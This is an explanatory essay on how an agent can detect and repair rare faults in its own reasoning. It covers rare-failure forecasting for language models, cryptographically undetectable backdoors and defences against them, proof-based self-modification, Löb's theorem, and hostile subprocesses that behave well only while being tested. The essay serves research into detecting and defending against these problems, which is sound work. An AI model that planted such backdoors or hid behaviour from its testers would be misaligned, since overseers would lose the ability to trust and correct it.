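Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot add a missing possibility to a model, since it only removes possibilities and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2013) develops a theory of the opposite process, in which possibilities are added. Its example is Columbus, who presumably allowed for shipwreck, turning back and reaching India, but could not have allowed for discovering a new continent.

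Their main result is that the ratios between old probabilities stay the same when a new possibility appears. Suppose an agent that processes orders believes that 60% arrive in one format and 40% in another. It then learns of a third format and gives it a probability of 10%. The old formats share the remaining 90% in the same proportion as before, so 60% becomes 54% and 40% becomes 36%.

The result depends on the assumption that the discovery does not change the agent's preferences between options that involve only the old possibilities. This is sometimes too strict, because a discovery may show that something the agent thought possible is not. Karni later generalised the theory with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) to allow for such cases.

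With fault B, a tiny change in beliefs has a large effect on the incentive. If the third format is the trigger and the agent correctly gives it a probability of one in a million, the probabilities of the other two formats fall only from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5999994 and 0.3999996. But the estimated loss from fault B rises from zero to 1 unit per decision, and the value of the search rises from −5,000 to 895,000 units.

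Karni and Vierø point out that the theory does not determine what probability the agent should give a newly discovered possibility. An agent that sets this probability too low may still not repair the fault. If it gives the third format a one-in-a-billion chance, it expects to lose only 1,000 units over a million decisions, and the search again seems not worth doing. The theory also does not explain what would lead to the discovery. Before the discovery, the probabilities of the possibilities the agent already knows add up to 1, so its calculations give it no reason to look for another.

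### An allowance for the unknown

The best reply to this argument is that an agent can know it overlooks things without knowing what they are. Dekel and colleagues accept that an agent may well know it is unaware of something, as long as it does not know what that thing is. An agent that has been surprised several times would be foolish to treat its current model as complete.

*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø 2014, final version 2017) describes such an agent. In Karni and Vierø's earlier theory, agents act as if their list of possibilities were complete, even after repeated discoveries. The later theory adds a "none of the above" outcome with its own probability and utility. The utility represents the agent's attitude to the unknown, which may be fear or excitement, and fear leads to more prudent choices.

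They illustrate this with two medicines, one in use for some time and one newly approved. Each may succeed, fail, or have a long-term side effect that nobody can yet describe. This gives nine possible states, and only the four without such a side effect can be fully described. A patient might be confident that the older medicine has no unknown side effects but unsure about the new one.

Suppose success is worth 100 units to the patient, failure 0, and an unforeseen effect −1,000. The older medicine succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise fails, so it is worth 70. The new one succeeds 80% of the time, fails 18% of the time and has an unforeseen effect the remaining 2% of the time. It is worth 80 − 20 = 60, so the patient stays with the older one. A patient who ignored the possibility of an unforeseen effect but kept the same ratio of successes to failures would value the new medicine at about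 82 and switch. Karni and Vierø also find that their two theories can lead to opposite choices of medicine, though in their comparison the patient finds the unknown attractive.

An agent can use the same kind of entry to protect itself against faults it cannot name. Let ε be the probability, on each decision, of meeting an input it has not thought of and mishandling it, and let *M* be the loss when that happens. If a general safeguard costs *g* units and prevents a fraction *s* of these losses over *N* decisions, its value is

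*N* × ε × *M* × *s* − *g*.

If an agent makes a million decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000 units, its expected loss is 1,000,000 units. A safeguard that prevents half the losses for 100,000 units then has an expected net value of 400,000 units. The agent has a good reason to buy it even if it hasn't thought of obsolete order formats.

Several safeguards fit this description. The agent could run a second, separately written program and hold any order on which the two disagree. It could prefer actions it can undo, such as reserving goods before paying for them. Or it could stop and ask for help whenever an order looks unlike any it has handled before. None of these removes fault B, but a disagreement between the two programs might expose the trigger before any loss occurs, and the agent would then have an ordinary reason to repair the fault.

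This reply refutes the claim that unconsidered inputs cannot give an agent any incentive, by replacing the missing term with a rough allowance. How much protection this provides depends on whether the agent can estimate the allowance sensibly and tell which actions are safer.

### How far general protection goes

The agent cannot estimate ε well from its own record. In the example above, the safeguard is worth buying only if ε is greater than 1 in 5 million. Suppose the agent has handled a million orders without a surprise. If ε were as high as 3 in a million, the agent would still have about a 5% chance of such a record, so it cannot tell from the record whether ε is above the threshold. To rule out values above the threshold with 95% confidence, it would need about 15 million orders without a surprise, which would take 41 years at 1,000 a day. Even that record would not be evidence about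 adversarial inputs.

Estimating *M* is harder still, since the agent must estimate the worst effect of something it cannot describe. If it uses the largest loss it has seen, it will underestimate any fault that causes a larger one. If it allows for losses of any size, a tiny chance of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else, as in Pascal's mugging, and the agent may never act.

An agent also can't determine from a surprise alone whether to raise or lower its allowance for unconsidered inputs. Karni and Vierø note that exploring the Earth left fewer regions to discover, while learning the structure of DNA raised questions nobody had thought to ask. Their theory allows an agent that finds a format missing from its model to conclude either that one fewer remains to be found or that the model is worse than it had supposed.

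An allowance also changes nothing if it applies equally to every option. If the patient expected an unforeseen effect from both medicines 2% of the time, each would lose 20 units of value, and the choice would depend only on the known outcomes. The allowance can change the agent's choice only if the agent believes that some options are less exposed to unforeseen effects than others. It will often believe this of the option it has used longest, which can count against self-repair. Its present code is like the older medicine, with a long record and no known side effects, and a rewritten version is like the new one. An agent worried about unforeseen effects may therefore keep its present code, including fault B.

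To be cautious in unfamiliar situations, the agent must recognise that they are unfamiliar. Suppose it flags 1% of orders for a person to check, at a cost of 1 unit each. Over a million orders, the checks cost 10,000 units. If the agent picked the orders at random, it would catch the trigger for fault B one time in a hundred, saving 10,000 units on average and breaking even. Any method better than chance would be worth using, provided that the person always noticed the problem.

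But a dangerous input can look more ordinary than most. An order for perishable goods might give the delivery date as 03/04. The agent has always read such dates as day then month, and it has never considered that anyone might write the month first. It arranges delivery for 3 April when the customer meant 4 March. A check for unusual orders would miss this one because it resembles thousands of others. Anyone who wanted to exploit the agent would choose an input of this kind.

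Adding a second program as a check has a similar weakness. If each program independently misread one order in a million, both would misread the same order only once in a trillion orders. But if the same team wrote both and never thought of dates with the month first, both will read 3/4 as 3 April. The agent may then take their agreement as evidence that the date is right, which is worse than having no second program.

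Reversible actions help even when the input looks familiar, as long as somebody notices the mistake in time. But the agent relies on its own model to judge which actions it can undo, and that model may be missing consequences as well as inputs. Safeguards can also cause harm. In their earlier paper, Karni and Vierø describe French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The doctors did not know that mosquitoes spread yellow fever, and the bowls became breeding grounds for them.

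A limit on how much any single decision can commit avoids several of these difficulties. If no order can cost the agent more than 10,000 units, the loss when fault B is triggered falls from 1,000,000 units to 10,000, whatever the trigger, even one that looks ordinary. The limit works without an estimate of ε, although the agent needs one to judge whether the limit is worth the delay to large orders. The limit must operate outside the faulty reasoning, or the trigger might disable it.

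Someone who knows the trigger could still send it 100 times and cause the original loss in full. But those would be 100 separate losses with something in common, and an agent that compared them might work out what its model lacked. Fault B would remain until it did.

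## Whether an agent can find a rare fault in itself

An agent that suspects it has unidentified faults can look for them before they do damage. It can test itself on sample inputs, use near misses to estimate how badly it will fail on rarer inputs, search deliberately for inputs it mishandles, or read its own code. Each method works well on some faults but not at all on others.

### Random testing

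To look for fault B, which loses 1,000,000 units on one input in a million, the agent could run a copy of itself in a simulator, feed it a random selection of real orders and check the results. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. If all *n* tests pass, the agent can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

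| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 |

Ruling out a fault at B's rate takes about 3,000,000 tests without a failure. At 1,000 decisions a day, that would take more than eight years, but a simulator could be much faster. If the agent has fault B, the tests have a 95% chance of exposing it. With a million decisions still to make, such an agent would save 950,000 units on average by testing for the fault and repairing it, so the tests are worth running if each uses less than about 0.3 units.

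Systems that handle more inputs need more tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets for language models typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. A model that passes all 1,000 test queries could still fail on three million queries in a billion.

The bound also holds only if the inputs the agent receives in use come from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose one past order in a million used the obsolete format that triggers fault B. The company then takes over a rival whose customers still use that format, and the share rises to one in a hundred. The failure rate is now 10,000 times higher, although the agent has not changed. An adversary who knows the trigger can raise the rate to 100% by sending only orders in that format.

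An agent can also miss failures that occur during its tests, since if it misreads a delivery date, it will misread it again when it checks the plan. If it makes up its test orders instead of replaying real ones, the tests will include only inputs it has thought of.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only success or failure doesn't show how close the agent came to failing. Jones and colleagues use that information to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. A language model's output is partly random, so a model that nearly always refuses a query about how to make chlorine gas may still have a small chance of answering it. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for each query in a sample and examine how the highest value grows with the number of queries.

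Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues give each query a score of −log(−log *p*), where *p* is its elicitation probability. Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with log *n*, so the researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it. On this line, each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *Q*(*n*) by the same factor.

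For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, it will be about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should then produce the instructions about 1.7% of the time, although no query in the original sample had a probability near that.

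Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

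Their longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the sample. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but testing this would take millions or billions of queries. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the sample, though they acknowledge that adversaries may adapt.

This approach suits faults that get worse gradually. If a delivery planner's errors grow with the number of stops, its results on routes with 5, 10 and 20 stops are evidence about routes with 200. But if the planner reads every date format correctly except an obsolete one, ordinary orders produce no near misses, so a line fitted to its ten worst results will not predict the failure.

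Newer methods estimate smaller probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a less safe version of a model to estimate how often the original gives a harmful answer to a particular query. Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain answer one time in ten and the original one time in a million. The method samples the unsafe version and counts each such answer as 1/100,000 of an answer. A hundred samples will contain about ten of these answers, which is enough for a rough estimate, whereas sampling the original would take millions. This helps an agent that already knows which query to examine, but it does not help the agent find that query.

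*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by breaking a rare event into a series of more common steps. If an input has a one in ten chance of passing each of nine thresholds, given that it has passed the one before, it has a one in a billion chance of passing them all. The agent can estimate the probability of each step from a modest sample, but it again needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to causing a failure.

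### Directed search

Most random tests use inputs that the agent handles well. A directed search uses the result of each test to choose the next input. Suppose an order has 20 yes-or-no features and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations triggers a fault in full. If the planner's error grows a little with each feature that matches the trigger, the agent can start with any order, change one feature at a time and keep the changes that increase the error. It will reach the trigger in at most 21 tests. If there is no error until all 20 features match, the results can't guide the search, and the agent will need about 500,000 tests on average.

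Directed search has exposed weaknesses that ordinary use did not reveal. For example, it has found unusual styles of play that beat strong Go programs. Researchers also search for faults in language models by optimising the wording of prompts or by retraining a model to bring out a behaviour. Jones and colleagues warn that these searches may find failures too rare to matter in practice. They also warn that a search may miss real failures because it varies the wrong part of the input, or because it stops at an input that is worse than similar ones but not the worst overall.

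*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses the first of these problems by combining search with an estimate of probability. Its method, RareTrap, starts from an explicit distribution over prompts and estimates how likely a prompt drawn from it is to produce severe behaviour. The study tested the method on ten models with public weights and on commercial models available only through an interface. Where the study also used random sampling, the two sets of estimates agreed closely. The study does not claim that its estimates are accurate for much rarer behaviour, where random sampling could not be used to check them.

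How much an agent learns from a failed search depends on how likely the search was to find a fault if there was one. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it has a fault like B. If its search would find such a fault 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 17%. If the search would find it only 5% of the time, the probability falls only to about 49%.

An agent could test its search for faults by planting known faults in copies of itself and counting how many the search finds. This is a sensible test, but the agent can plant only the kinds of fault it can think of, and its success rate on those may poorly predict its success rate on other kinds.

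### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

An agent that can read its own program may not need tests to find a fault in its reasoning. The traveller who went in circles between three cities, for example, could find his fault by writing down his preferences. But a trained neural network has no such list to read, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. For some networks, even an inspector who sees every weight provably cannot find a certain kind of fault in a reasonable time.

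The proof concerns backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only on particular trigger inputs. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a program to decide on loan applications. The program does well on the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key. The company can use the key to change any application slightly, perhaps only in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the program approves it.

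One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a routine that treats one part of the application as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the program's decision if the signature is valid. Without the key, finding even one application on which the altered program differs from the original would require forging a signature. This is infeasible if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

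In this version, the bank could still notice the extra routine by reading the code. Similarly, an agent that found such a routine in itself could delete it without discovering a trigger.

A second construction also withstands inspection of the code. It applies to a simple network whose first layer has random weights. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but cheats when it generates the random weights by hiding a secret pattern in them. Adding that pattern to an input reverses the network's answer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish these weights from honestly generated ones, even given the whole network and its training data. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids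 of points in many dimensions, cannot be solved efficiently. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this result covers only networks with a single layer of this kind, whose weights come from a known random distribution. The weights of an ordinary pre-trained model do not come from any distribution that an inspector could write down. But *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks whose first layer is fixed, random and compresses the input, and whose later layers roughly preserve the distances between the first layer's outputs. If the compression is strong enough, even an inspector with unlimited computing power has almost no chance of telling a network with a backdoor from one without.

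### Removing a fault without finding it

Later work showed that an agent can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Its method develops an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose an agent's addition routine works with the numbers from 0 to 999 and wraps around to 0 after 999. It adds every pair correctly except 58 and 67, which is one pair in a million. To add 58 and 67 safely, the agent picks a random number, say 412. It adds 412 to 58 to get 470, and subtracts 412 from 67, which wraps around to 655. It then adds 470 and 655, which wraps around to 125. This is the correct answer, and the agent never had to add 58 and 67 directly.

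The trick fails only if the random number is 0 or 67, a chance of 2 in 1,000. If the agent does the sum three times with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer, it goes wrong about once in 80,000 attempts. The protection works even if an adversary keeps sending the same pair, and the agent never finds out which pair was faulty.

Goldwasser and colleagues extended this idea in 2024 to some machine-learning models. For instance, if the right answers lie close to a linear function, their method runs the model on two random points on a line through the input and uses the outputs to estimate the right answer at the input. It repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. A backdoor at the input itself has no effect, because the method never runs the model there. In the basic version, though, small errors at the random points can grow in proportion to the number of input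 variables.

These methods require a model that is accurate on average, which a user can check with a random sample. They also require the true answers to have a known mathematical structure, which the user generally has to assume. A planner might reasonably assume that fuel use is roughly linear in a load's weight, but no similar rule determines what a customer meant by 03/04. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems.

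### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

An agent might also leave a fault in place and try to recognise its trigger when it appears. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). An attacker chooses a sound function, and a trigger input is then selected at random. The attacker builds a faulty function that differs from the sound one on that trigger and on at most a small fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender sees either the sound function with a random input or the faulty function with its trigger, and must say which.

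If the defender has unlimited computing power, it can win by training several new models on samples of the suspect model's answers. The new models then vote on the input, and the defender raises an alarm if the majority disagrees with the suspect model. This works because a small enough sample will probably miss the faulty inputs. If the fault affects one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 answers has less than a one in five chance of including any faulty ones.

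But the samples must also be large enough to learn from. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defence is reliable only if ε is small compared with 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different functions a class of models can represent. For neural networks, *d* is similar to the number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, the guarantee therefore covers only faults that affect far fewer than one input in a billion, and fault B is too common to be covered. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* notes that the theoretical bound for neural networks is notoriously weak. If networks learn from fewer examples than the theory requires, the defence will work better than the bound implies.

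When the defender has to be efficient, its success depends on the class of models. Christiano and colleagues show that efficient defence is possible for any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Defence is especially quick for small decision trees when every input is equally likely. These trees reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the defender only has to count the questions used for the input. An unusually long series is suspicious, because an attacker changing very few answers has to hide the change deep in the tree.

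No efficient defence exists for computer circuits in general if one-way functions and a strong method of scrambling programs both exist. The proof uses Boolean circuits, which can express roughly what neural networks can, so under the same assumptions no efficient method of this type could protect every possible network.

### Faults that nobody planted

Backdoors are hard to find because someone designed them to be, and most reasoning faults have no designer. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the scrambled circuits in their proof. Bogdanov and colleagues similarly point out that cryptography usually depends on careful design and can fail after a small change. This is a good reason to expect most accidental faults to be easier to find than the hardest planted ones.

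However, Bogdanov and colleagues show that even honest networks of the kind they study contain hidden weaknesses. Every such network has pairs of different inputs to which it gives almost the same output. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm can find such a pair without a planted key. The pairs arise without anyone planting them, because the network compresses its inputs with a random layer, which is a common technique in machine learning.

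Such weaknesses are less worrying because an adversary also has limited computing power. If no efficient search can find a pair, an adversary without a key cannot find one to exploit. Ordinary use is also unlikely to produce one, because otherwise recording ordinary inputs would be an efficient way to find them. Fault B, by contrast, appears once in a million uses, so a few million random tests will probably reveal it, even if it is hard to detect in the weights, as long as the agent recognises the failure when it occurs. Goldwasser and colleagues likewise note that the triggers for an undetectable backdoor must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data.

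Trained networks are hard to understand even when nobody has deliberately obscured them, and Christiano and colleagues consider it much more plausible that a fault would be hidden this way than by cryptography. An accidental fault that appears on one input in a trillion could be too rare for random tests to find, produce no gradually increasing errors to guide a directed search, and be spread over millions of weights that neither the agent nor its designers can interpret. An adversary might still find it by luck or by studying how the system was built.

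Faults that a network learned from bad examples may be easier to find. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a backdoor solely by choosing the labels on training examples. If training can teach a network the rule for recognising triggers, a defender can learn that rule by running the same training on the same number of labelled examples. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, attacker and defender both succeeded when the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, and did no better than chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

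The same reasoning should apply if a careless clerk accidentally mislabelled the old orders. But the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, and Kaneko points out that access to a model's weights does not supply them. An agent with a rare fault usually has too few of these examples.

An agent's training records might contain some of the inputs that trigger its fault. ARC suggests that information about how a model was trained could help expose behaviour hidden in its weights, much as having an attacker's secret key would. An agent that kept its records could look for the clerk's orders and compare them with the rest. It would find nothing if its fault came from a gap in the data, as when every customer in the records wrote the day before the month. Retraining on those records would not help either, because the new model would learn to read dates the same way.

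## Whether an agent can trust the reasoning that does the repairing

An agent that has found a fault must still judge whether a proposed repair is right, and it may have to use the faulty reasoning to do so. Suppose the delivery planner that fails to carry digits receives a new addition routine and checks its sums against the old routine's. For 58 plus 67, the new routine gives 125 and the old one gives 115, so the planner rejects the repair. It could avoid this mistake by checking the sum with tally marks, which involve no carrying. A fault in the rules by which an agent accepts or rejects changes is harder to get around, because every repair has to pass those rules, including a repair to the rules themselves.

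### Rewriting only after a proof

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a system that changes its own code only when it has proved that the change would be an improvement. The Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other generates candidate rewrites and searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has a higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of its software, including the program that searches for proofs.

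Utility here is typically the machine's expected total reward over its remaining lifetime, taking into account the cost of computation. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the rewards and costs, and whatever the designers know about the environment.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it can still find a better rewrite later. Suppose one rewrite would gain 100 units but rule out another, worth 150, that the machine would otherwise find an hour later. The required theorem is then false for the first rewrite, so the machine cannot prove it and waits. This is why Schmidhuber calls the machine's self-changes globally optimal, relative to its axioms, its resources and its initial way of searching.

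The design partly protects the machine from faults in the reasoning that does the repairing. The search program can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so it cannot insert an invalid step. A fault in the search may waste time or miss a good repair, but it cannot make the machine accept a bad one. The machine still has to rely on those instructions, the hardware that runs them and the axioms. If an axiom wrongly implies that customers always write the day before the month, the machine can validly prove that a rewrite will deliver every order on time, and then deliver an order for 4 March, written as 3/4, on 3 April.

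The demand for proof also makes the machine pass over good repairs. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. He is not worried by this, since humans cannot do much either where no proof exists. He seems to dismiss the problem too quickly, because engineers often adopt an unproven repair after it has passed a thousand tests. A Gödel machine can use such evidence, since the theorem it must prove is about expected utility, but only if its axioms connect test results with future performance.

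*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects more broadly to agents based on proof, on the grounds that AI's recent success came after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. If an agent's reasoning is spread over a billion weights, the agent may be far from able to find a proof about how it will handle every order, even if one exists.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A repair can also change how an agent will judge later repairs. The agent then has to approve a successor without being able to check most of the conclusions it will reach. Salib's argument was about successors with different goals, but this difficulty arises even if the successor has the same goals.

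Suppose an agent and its successor use the same proof system, and the successor will take an action only if it proves the action safe. To approve the successor, the agent wants a proof that whatever the system proves safe really is safe. The proof has to cover every action, including dangerous ones such as emptying a company's bank account. So the agent must be able to prove that if the system proves that emptying the account is safe, then emptying the account is safe.

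That looks harmless, but Löb's theorem rules it out. In the notation that Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use, □*P* means that the system can prove *P*, and the theorem is

□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*.

In words, if the system can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true, then it can prove *P*. So the agent can prove "if the system proves that emptying the account is safe, then it is safe" only if it can also prove that emptying the account is safe. The same is true of every other action, so either the agent cannot prove in general that the actions its system proves safe are safe, or its system proves every action safe and its proofs are worthless.

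The theorem's own proof uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *P*". Assume that the system can prove □*P* → *P*. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the system could prove *L*, it could also prove that *L* is provable, and from these two it could prove *P*. So □*L* implies □*P*.
2. By the assumption, □*P* implies *P*. So □*L* implies *P*.
3. Step 2 is what *L* amounts to, so the system has now proved *L*.
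4. The system can therefore prove □*L*, and by step 2 it can prove *P*.

These steps require very little beyond the self-referring sentence, mainly that the system can combine its results and prove that it has proved them. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the standard logics of knowledge and belief make the same assumptions, and most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on one of those logics. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the obstacle.

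An agent could avoid this problem by building a successor with a weaker proof system, since a strong system can often prove a weaker one sound, but each generation would then be weaker than the last. Suppose the agent's system consists of a basic system plus three extra assumptions, each of which says that the system before it is sound. The agent can approve a successor with two of these assumptions, which can approve one with a single assumption, which can approve one with none. That last agent cannot approve any successor as strong as itself.

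The obstacle does not block every repair. The delivery planner can still replace its addition routine, because it needs to prove only that the new routine adds correctly, and it can do that directly. The obstacle also does not favour leaving the agent unchanged. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such an agent cannot affirm that even its original reasoning is sound. If it rejected every successor for lack of a proof of soundness, it would have the same reason to reject its own future decisions.

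### Trusting a successor without predicting it

Some way of trusting a better reasoner must be possible, because people do it. The forum page *Vingean reflection* describes how the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not foresee its moves, but knew how it searched through possible games and had good grounds to believe that it was playing to win. Researchers use the term "Vingean reflection" for this kind of abstract reasoning about a system whose exact outputs one cannot predict. In a more everyday example from Demski and Garrabrant, someone plans a driving route through a new city and relies on their future self to work out each step on foot.

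They describe two ways for a theory of such trust to fail. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts the output of its own reasoning runs into Löb's theorem, while one that does so without a reason can fall into what they call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has fault A, which loses it 1,000 units a day, and will accept any plan that eventually removes the fault. Each morning it concludes that it can leave the repair to the next day's version of itself, so it never makes the repair.

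Research on tiling agents looks for properties that each agent in a series would choose to pass on to the next. In a 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff constructed infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and no agent's proof system ever falls below a set strength. *Paradoxes of rational agency* offers another remedy, which adds a notion of what an agent may assert, distinct from what it can prove. But Demski and Garrabrant noted in 2019 that the results up to then covered only limited sorts of agents, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one.

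Agents that reason with probabilities can trust their own reasoning more easily, because Löb's theorem does not hold for them, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this in *Understanding Trust*. They define an agent as trusting a later decision-maker if the agent, given the chance to modify that decision-maker, would not prefer to do so. They then ask when an agent that follows updateless decision theory would trust itself.

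Their simplest result is about an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. A robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron could instead pretend to do so and then behave exactly as the rewired robot would have. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so self-modification is never strictly better. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because no realistic agent can choose all its responses at once, and an agent that did would have no later decisions to trust.

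A more realistic version of the agent chooses each response separately, which can give it a reason to modify itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of the first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2, so it presses red. By the same reasoning, it may press red both times and get $5 instead of $10. Demski and colleagues prove that the agent has no strict preference for modifying itself if such traps are absent and several other conditions hold.

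One of the strong conditions requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be without knowing what the choice is, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this condition and finds that if the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by up to some amount, it can overrate a self-modification by up to the same amount. The problem disappears only if the error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, for every modification it could make.

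The condition that matters more for self-repair is that the agent is certain it always takes the action its decision rule selects, which amounts to being certain that it never miscalculates. An agent with the rare fault B could be mistakenly certain of this. The theorem would still apply to it, since the conditions concern what the agent believes, and the faulty agent, like a sound one, would see no advantage in changing its reasoning.

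*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires an agent to trust its successor only approximately and over a limited period. This is a sensible concession, but small risks accumulate over generations. If each agent has a 1% chance of approving a bad successor, the chance that 100 successive approvals are all good is about 37%.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every change a system makes to itself should come with a proof, so that people can establish properties of the whole system. Such a property could be much narrower than sound reasoning. For example, each new version of an ordering agent might have to come with a proof that no single order can exceed 10,000 units. As long as the program that checks these proofs stays fixed and works correctly, the limit holds in every generation, even if the agents reason badly about everything else. Keeping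 the checker fixed also means that the agent cannot repair it.

### Faults that behave like opponents

Tests on ordinary inputs give some idea of how common random faults are, because the timing of those faults doesn't serve any goal. A hostile subprocess, which the forum literature calls a daemon, is a part of an agent's own computation that pursues a different goal. It can time its damage to best serve that goal.

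An agent might unintentionally create a subprocess whose goals differ from its own. Demski and Garrabrant describe a house-building agent that starts a subprocess to work on the stairs. If the subprocess aims only at good stairs, it may favour plans that spoil the house. The danger is greater when the agent searches a very large set of programs for one that performs well, because some of those programs may have goals of their own and perform well only while the agent is testing them.

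Testing cannot, in general, establish that reasoning is trustworthy. Suppose a program should always print 1, and that printing even one 0 would be catastrophic. An observer who can't interpret the program's code can only watch its output. To be sure it will never print a 0, the observer would have to wait for the longest time that any program of that length can print 1s before printing a 0. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this time grows with the program's length faster than any computable function.

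In a forum post, *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor examined whether a perfect reasoner would have this problem. She imagined an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets itself, or simulate an alien civilisation and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens may have reasons to design a working rocket, but they might fill it with robots that serve the aliens' values.

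Taylor turned this into a small formal model. A rocket design is a string of bits that works if its random-looking hash starts with 100 zeros, and the design's first bit determines whether it is treacherous. The agent can check any design with one calculation but would have to try about 10³⁰ random designs to find one that works. The simulated alien knows two working designs, one of them treacherous. Both parties follow causal decision theory. The alien sends the treacherous design, and the agent confirms the 100 zeros and builds it.

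In this model, the agent is not careless and can even see the treachery. If a working rocket is worth 10 units to the agent and treachery reduces this by 1, accepting the design gains it 9 units, while refusing leaves it with no rocket. It loses the 1 unit only because the alien knows something it does not.

Taylor thought this was the strange part of the model. The alien exists only as a calculation inside the agent, so the agent has already computed whatever the alien knows. An ideal agent would learn the fact directly, pick the honest design and ignore the alien's message, so the alien could not manipulate it. She allowed that this might fail if simulating minds with other values were the most efficient way to learn certain facts and the agent could not extract those facts from the simulation.

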